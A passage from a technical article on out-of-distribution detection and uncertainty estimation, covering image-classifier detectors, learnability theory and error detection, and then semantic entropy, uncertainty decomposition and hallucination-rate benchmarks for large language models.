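Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, though each has a single official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations that list all the valid labels to find the images with several. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

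The ambiguity in these photographs is aleatoric. A picture of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse, and more training data would not make one label right and the other wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the MSP than against measures of epistemic uncertainty. If every network in an ensemble splits its probability evenly between "keyboard" and "mouse", the mutual information is zero, so a detector based on mutual information would correctly accept the photograph.

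In practice, mutual information often fails to make this distinction. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. Mutual information rose together with aleatoric uncertainty and was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When they discarded the images with the worst scores and measured accuracy on the rest, mutual information performed worse than both aleatoric uncertainty and the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

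That result is evidence against one estimate from one small ensemble, but not against the idea of epistemic uncertainty. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test, feature density did separate ambiguous digits from images of clothing.

### Unfamiliar images with confident labels

Li and colleagues report the opposite kind of failure in their tests of 14 ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over three OOD collections, the FPR@95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for max-logit, energy and entropy. The rates varied widely. With entropy, one classifier accepted 31% of the texture images, and another accepted more than 85% of ImageNet-OOD.

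A network's features might still contain information that its logits lose. To test this, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD examples. The classifier still could not fully separate new ID images from new OOD ones. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

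A linear classifier can't show that this shortfall is irreducible, although Li and colleagues call it that. If the ID features filled a ball and the OOD features formed a shell around it, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the center would do so perfectly. The shortfall is therefore an estimate of how much the features overlap, and a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

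They also found that many features only hinder detection. When they used the OOD images to choose a smaller set of feature combinations, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist images harder to detect, so a developer who doesn't know which inputs will arrive can't choose the best combinations in advance. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the MSP helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

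The usual scores therefore often fail to detect gaps in what a network has learned, but those gaps may still exist. A network trained only on cars and trucks has learned nothing about dogs, so a score that stays low for a dog has also failed as a measure of knowledge.

New classes pose a deeper problem, because a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is usually defined in terms of the probabilities of the listed labels. If the only labels are "car" and "truck", neither is right for a picture of a dog, so the network has no correct answer to learn. More pictures of cars and trucks could make its predictions for dogs more consistent without making them any better.

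### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with enough data?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian methods cannot be what identifies OOD inputs. With unlimited ID data, the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would disappear for every input, but OOD inputs would still exist.

They illustrated this by fitting only a new last layer on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The layer classified images as airplanes, dogs or trucks, and they applied a Laplace approximation to it. As the training set grew, the approximate posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to a single network's.

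Whether this happens in general depends on the functions a model allows. The last layer in the experiment has 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights, and the model uses the same weights to predict every input's class. Enough training examples of airplanes, dogs and trucks therefore determine the predictions for nearly everything else, as in D'Angelo and Henning's example with two hypotheses.

A different model can stay uncertain about a hospital it has no data from. Suppose it has separate unknown disease rates for hospitals A and B, and initially treats all values of each as equally likely. A million labeled scans from A reduce the standard deviation of A's rate to 0.0005 or less. The standard deviation of B's rate remains 0.29, because the model doesn't connect the two rates. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel behaves similarly in practice.

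So epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere only if data from one region determine the model's predictions in another. The experiment shows that this happens with a last-layer approximation, but not that it must happen with every Bayesian model.

It may also be correct to link the two hospitals. If the disease is equally common at both, a model that assumes so can learn B's rate from A's scans. Its confidence about B's rate would then be justified, even though scans from B are OOD by origin.

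### Four combinations of familiarity and knowledge

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues give examples of such disagreements in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a factor of 2 and 38% at a factor of 4. The network labeled one photograph of a cat correctly at every brightness, and mislabeled one of a frog even before it was brightened.

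These images fill a table, with a dinosaur as an example of a new class. In the table, "known" means the network has learned enough to give the right label.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labeled correctly | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labeled incorrectly |
| **Unfamiliar** | A brightened photograph of a cat, still labeled correctly | A photograph of a dinosaur, which has no correct label among the ten classes |

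An ideal OOD detector would reject the bottom row, and an ideal measure of ignorance would be high in the right-hand column. Their results would match for the ordinary cat and the dinosaur but differ for the frog and the brightened cat. Tests that use only new classes as OOD inputs leave out cases like the brightened cat, so they make familiarity and knowledge look more alike than they are.

One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because the network could have guessed. Accuracy over many similar images is better evidence. The 80% accuracy at a factor of 2 is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

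An ambiguous digit fits neither column well, because a network may have learned everything there is to learn about it and still be unable to predict its label.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether they want a network to handle shifted inputs or to flag them. Designers often build image networks so that moving an object across the picture hardly changes the prediction, which makes the prediction a poor signal that the object has moved. Training a network to be uncertain can also make it less accurate on familiar classes. After outlier exposure with images from 597 other classes, a CIFAR-10 network lost more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift. Li and colleagues averaged three runs but used only one architecture and one set of outliers, so the loss may be different with others.

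More knowledge can even make OOD inputs easier to detect. Li and colleagues compared 54 classifiers, some of them pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the ImageNet-OOD images come from. Among the most accurate classifiers, the pretrained ones were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images with the MSP, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly differed from that of the others. They had probably learned features that indicate when none of the 1,000 labels fits. These images are OOD only relative to the last stage of training, and a pretrained network has more knowledge of them than one that was never trained on anything similar.

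### A worse density model can be a better detector

Using density does not avoid the problem, even though density concerns inputs and not labels. The ideal test also needs the density of the out-of-distribution source, which is unknown. Li and colleagues show that without it, a model that fits the in-distribution data better can be a worse detector.

In their example, ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The developer fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean, then flags inputs that have low density under the fitted distribution. The table adds a second possible source of OOD data, centered on −2.

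| Mean of the fitted model | Average log density of ID data | AUROC, OOD data centered on 2 | AUROC, OOD data centered on −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.42 | 86% | 86% |
| −1 | −1.92 | 92% | 50% |
| −2 | −3.42 | 92% | 14% |

The correct model, with mean 0, gives the ID data the highest density but isn't the best detector of data centered on 2, because it also flags very negative numbers, which are almost never OOD in this example. Moving the mean to the left corrects this, and Li and colleagues point out that the ideal mean is minus infinity.

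As the last column shows, a wrong model with its mean moved to the left helps only if the developer knows that OOD data will arrive on the right. Without that knowledge, the correct model is the safer choice because it works equally well on both sides.

Li and colleagues found the same thing with real features. They modeled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one normal distribution per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did so, the model fitted ID images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

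A density model can also learn distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, split evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies will assign a typical dog a much lower density than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect airplanes. Someone has to decide which differences matter, because the data alone don't determine this.

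### When can a detector learn from ID examples alone?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what a method must assume about OOD inputs that it never sees. It defines OOD detection as learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if some method, given only ID examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector on every pair of distributions in the family as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for any share α of OOD inputs in use, since nobody knows that share in advance.

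They prove that this requires what they call the linear condition. For every pair and every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) · lowest error on ID inputs + α · lowest error on OOD inputs

In other words, a single detector must be able to achieve the lowest possible error on both ID and OOD inputs. This is usually impossible when the distributions overlap. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But for normal distributions centered on 0 and 2, with α = 0.5, the best single detector has its threshold at 1 and is wrong 16% of the time. More ID examples cannot help, because they carry no information about how common OOD inputs will be.

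Learning to detect OOD inputs can fail even when the training and OOD distributions don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the examples don't determine whether a gap belongs to the training distribution or to an OOD one. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method succeeds for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

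Detection becomes learnable if ID and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. In that case, Garov and Chaudhuri's method amounts to accepting an input if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more ID inputs as the training set grows.

However, the training set may have to be enormous. Suppose ID inputs can lie anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. If the square is divided into a grid of nine equal cells, any two points in the same cell are within 0.5 of each other, so one example in each cell covers the whole square. The same construction for a ten-dimensional cube needs 7¹⁰ cells, or about 282 million. The guarantee is therefore of little direct use for raw images, which have far more dimensions, though real images may occupy a much smaller region.

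This detector never uses the training labels, so it could correctly flag every dinosaur image as out of distribution without being able to tell a cat from a frog. This is another way that detecting where an input came from differs from recognizing what it shows.

In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extend the theory to AUROC. They conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style, but that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

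### Detecting errors whatever their cause

If a detector is meant to prevent harm from wrong predictions, one could test for wrong predictions directly. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and a detector should reject everything else. The same image can therefore be in scope for one network but not for another. In the table of four cases, this detector should reject the frog and the dinosaur and accept both cats.

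This goal is attractive partly because it needs no definition of OOD. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They warn that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they could simulate because they knew which test images were OOD. They tested two architectures on each of 27 OOD datasets, covering new classes, altered images such as blurred ones, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. For new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

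These percentages depend heavily on the mixture of inputs, and detecting only OOD inputs helps less when they are rarer. Take a classifier that is 94% accurate on ID images. In a test with 10,000 ID images and 10,000 images of new classes, it misclassifies 600 ID images and all 10,000 others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images show new classes, the classifier makes 594 errors on ID images and 100 on the others, and the same detector catches 14%.

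Which method looks best also depends on whether the goal is to detect OOD inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and got different rankings for the two goals. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, max-logit with a CIFAR-10 classifier ranked twelfth on ordinary test images and eleventh on corrupted ones, but first or second on three collections of new classes.

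Trying to detect errors rather than unfamiliar inputs can also change how one builds a detector. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat every training image as normal, but a detector of errors should arguably leave out those the network gets wrong, such as the 127 out of 50,000 that a ResNet-34 mislabeled on CIFAR-10. Guérin and colleagues tried this with a detector that accepts an input if its features fall within the ranges seen in training. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

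Error detection is still a goal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to camera-based aircraft landing and counts an input as within scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it.

Testing for errors doesn't remove the problem of unforeseen inputs, since someone still has to choose the test images. A detector that catches every error in a test with no dinosaur images may still accept one. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD images in such tests.

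The probability of an error is not a measure of ignorance either. An error detector should flag an ambiguous digit even though more training data would not resolve the ambiguity. Total uncertainty is therefore a more natural score for error detection than epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Combining familiarity with label uncertainty

Aldomà and colleagues propose to keep the usual uncertainty about labels and add what they call domain uncertainty, which concerns how plausible the input itself is given the training data D. They combine the two in the joint distribution:

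p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

The first factor is the density of the input, and the second is the predicted probability of the label. If either is low, the product is low, so the dinosaur should get a low score even if the classifier assigns a high probability to the label "frog".

In their test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, weighting the predictions by the true input density did much better than the MSP at deciding which images to discard. But they supplied the true density, which no deployed model would have, so the test shows only how much a developer could gain from a perfect estimate of familiarity. They acknowledge that good density estimates are hard to obtain for images.

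The two factors also have very different scales. With ten classes, the top probability can vary only between 0.1 and 1, whereas Glow's densities for house numbers and CIFAR-10 images differed enormously. If the two were multiplied, the class probabilities would have almost no influence, and the house numbers would look more trustworthy than the CIFAR-10 images. A usable version would have to rescale the density, which requires the same choices that Yoon and Kim, and Carlotti and colleagues, had to make.

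Even when the factors are well scaled, you can't tell from their product why a score is low, just as you can't from DUQ's single distance. An input with a familiarity of 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.5 scores 0.45, as does one with those values swapped. Aldomà and colleagues concede that the joint distribution does not separate the sources of uncertainty. A hospital that only wants to send doubtful scans to a doctor may not need that separation, but it does if it has to decide whether to repeat a blurred scan or collect more training data from a new scanner.

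## What counts as unfamiliar for a large language model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training data cover much of the public web, so few subjects are completely new to it. Developers seldom publish the data, so outsiders usually can't check whether an input is OOD. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that different sentences can mean the same thing, so a language model's possible outputs are not mutually exclusive in the way an image classifier's classes are.

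A user may want a warning about an unusual prompt (the text given to the model), a fact the model never learned, or an answer that is likely to be wrong, and these don't always occur together.

| Question | Unusual prompt? | Fact never learned? | Answer likely wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France, with the question spelled backwards | Yes | No | Not if the model can decode it |
| The birthday of a village mayor, in plain English | No | Probably | Yes, unless the model declines |
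| A plain question that most websites answer wrongly | No | The model learned a falsehood | Yes |

Most of the methods tested on language models address the last column, so they detect errors and not OOD inputs.

### Why the probability of a sentence misleads

A language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary at every step, so each token has a maximum softmax probability (MSP). In a multiple-choice test, a single token can carry the answer, and the MSP remains a usable score. For a free-text answer s, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the whole sentence:

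p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.04. Some researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Kuhn and colleagues note that this correction has little theoretical justification. It in effect assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is only sometimes true.

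A separate problem is that a model can split its probability among paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. No sentence has a probability above 0.5, but the model names Paris 90% of the time.

The same product, computed over the prompt, is an unreliable test for unusual prompts. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times is highly predictable after the first few repetitions, so it can be far more probable than an ordinary passage of the same length. Glow had a similar weakness, rating images of a single color as the most probable.

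### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of sentences. The procedure needs one model and no extra training:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model trained to judge such implications makes the comparison.
3. Give each group a probability, either by adding up the probabilities of its sentences or by counting its share of the answers.
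4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

- "Canberra."
- "It's Canberra."
- "The capital is Canberra."
- "Canberra is Australia's capital."
- "Sydney."

The first four sentences form one group and the fifth forms another, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. Treating all five sentences as different answers would give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the fifth sentence were another way of saying Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but treating all five as different would still give 2.32 bits.

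*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls this version, which only counts answers, discrete semantic entropy. It works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. It also avoids a flaw in the formula that Kuhn and colleagues give for estimating entropy from samples. Read literally, that formula averages −log p over the groups with equal weight, however common each group is. In the Paris example, the formula gives 1.74 bits, although the true entropy over the two meanings is 0.47 bits.

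In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. They sampled ten answers per question from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for the entropy of the sentences themselves and 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

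Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, one sampled answer gave only the year and others gave the full date. The method put them in different groups and wrongly indicated uncertainty. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) groups answers by distance instead of testing whether they imply each other. It represents each answer as a point and gathers nearby points around a typical answer, so that a person can inspect the groups. It reports only a limited loss of performance.

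### When every answer is wrong in the same way

If all five answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. A model that has learned a common misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, so sampling again doesn't reveal the error. An ensemble whose members share an error has the same weakness. *Semantic Energy* (2025) also attributes some of the method's failures to its reliance on entropy, and proposes an alternative.

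Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations make up a large share of real errors, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle catch other kinds of error too. This holds for the models they tested, which included LLaMA 2. A model that has learned more may make fewer of these arbitrary errors, so consistent errors would make up a larger share of the total.

### Reading the network's activations

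Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Looking for signs of uncertainty in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, takes less computation. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the final activations whether an answer would be correct. Its AUROC averaged 68.7%, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, so the classifier is itself vulnerable to distributional shift.

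*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier on a model's activations to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This training doesn't require labeled correct answers, but even a perfect probe would still score a misconception that the model repeats consistently as certain.

Neither of these classifiers is trained to recognize an unusual prompt. One could apply the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's activations, but the method needs examples of familiar inputs, and no outsider has the original training data. A hospital could use its own past queries as the reference set. The detector would then flag prompts unlike those the hospital usually receives, but many of the flagged prompts might be routine for a model trained on the web.

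### Splitting ambiguity from ignorance

Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. A model may give several answers because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has several meanings. The standard decomposition needs several models, and training several large language models is usually too expensive. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead. A language model writes several clarified versions of it, such as "Who is the president of this country? 'This country' refers to the US." The main model answers each version several times, and

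entropy of all answers = disagreement between versions + average entropy within each version

This decomposition has the same form as the one for ensembles, but the labels are swapped. Disagreement between clarified versions of the question counts as aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question's ambiguity, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic.

| Case | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
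|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, known facts | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear question, unknown fact | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair of numbers gives the shares of two possible answers. A question about the next toss of a fair coin would also produce the second row, because no rewording of the question determines the outcome. The method would count pure chance as lack of knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term is valid only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that it departs from the usual definition.

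Hou and colleagues tested their method's aleatoric term on 200 questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear, using GPT-3.5 with ten sampled answers. It identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 71.7%, against 54.9% for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 89.8% when the dataset's own clarifications replaced the machine-written ones, which suggests that writing good clarifications is the hard part. Hou and colleagues also imitated an ensemble by giving the same model five different sets of worked examples. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both kinds of question, so it was useless for telling them apart.

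*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer the source from the answers alone, without rewriting the question. The frequencies of the answers can't be enough, since both rows of the table have the same total, but their content may help. If the answers name the presidents of five countries, the question was probably ambiguous, whereas five different birthdays for one mayor suggest that the model doesn't know the date.

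### Does the division suit a conversation?

Hou and colleagues call ambiguity irreducible because no amount of learning tells a model which country a user means. In a conversation, though, the model can ask, and the reply removes the ambiguity. A model with access to a search engine can also fill a gap in its knowledge without further training. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are usually distinguished by whether more training data would help, so the distinction is of little use in deciding what the model should do next.

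The split can still be useful even if "aleatoric" is the wrong name for a vague question. Hou and colleagues suggest asking the user to choose among clarifications when the first term is high and supplying more knowledge when the second is high. That advice depends on whether the estimates indicate the right remedy.

The epistemic half of the division is harder to defend. Aldomà and colleagues observe that researchers have variously defined epistemic uncertainty as the number of plausible models, disagreement among models, and low density in feature space, and have often treated it as whatever remains once aleatoric uncertainty is removed. Hou and colleagues' second term is such a remainder. Aldomà and colleagues' experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how badly the division works for conversation.

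### Could a language model report its evidence?

A single network that reports its own uncertainty would be especially valuable for large language models because ensembles of them require so much computation. Kuhn and colleagues mention Prior Networks as a possibility for this reason. But Hofman and colleagues describe principled uncertainty quantification for language models as largely unexplored in 2026, and evidential deep learning (EDL) does not transfer easily to these models.

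EDL needs a fixed list of classes. The obvious list for a language model is its vocabulary, but evidence for the next token is largely evidence about wording. EDL also adds 1 for each class, which would severely lower the probabilities of likely tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, though R-EDL's smaller constant would help.

One could instead treat groups of answers as the classes and count sampled answers as evidence. Four answers for Canberra and one for Sydney would turn a flat Dirichlet into one with parameters (5, 2), and 5,000 answers in the same proportions would give (4001, 1001). The second distribution is much narrower, although the model has learned nothing more. The samples are evidence about how the model tends to answer, not about Australia. The argument of Bengs and colleagues also applies here, since the next token in a training text is a label like any other, and a network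 cannot learn from such labels how wide its distribution should be.

### How often leading models guess

Developers can also train a model to decline when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions from six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

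wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), which introduced the test, argued that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question.

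The Gemini and Opus figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The shares of wrong answers, the share correct for Opus and the rate for Fable are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
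|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | not reported | not reported | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | not reported | not reported | 59% |

Answering more questions correctly and guessing less are different abilities. Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra came second, yet when they didn't answer correctly, both gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Fable did this at a higher rate than Opus but gave fewer wrong answers overall, because it answered more questions correctly.

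The rate measures abstention, the decision to answer or decline. A model that declined every question would get the best possible score, 0%, without distinguishing between questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 8%. The rate also varies with effort settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, although the setting changes neither the training data nor how familiar the questions are.

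Some wrong answers are learned rather than guessed. A model that repeats a false date it learned is counted the same way as one that makes a date up. Testing OOD detection would require knowing which facts were in each model's training data, and having a score for every question so that AUROC could be computed. Questions about events after a model's training cutoff would meet the first requirement, since the model cannot have learned the answers.
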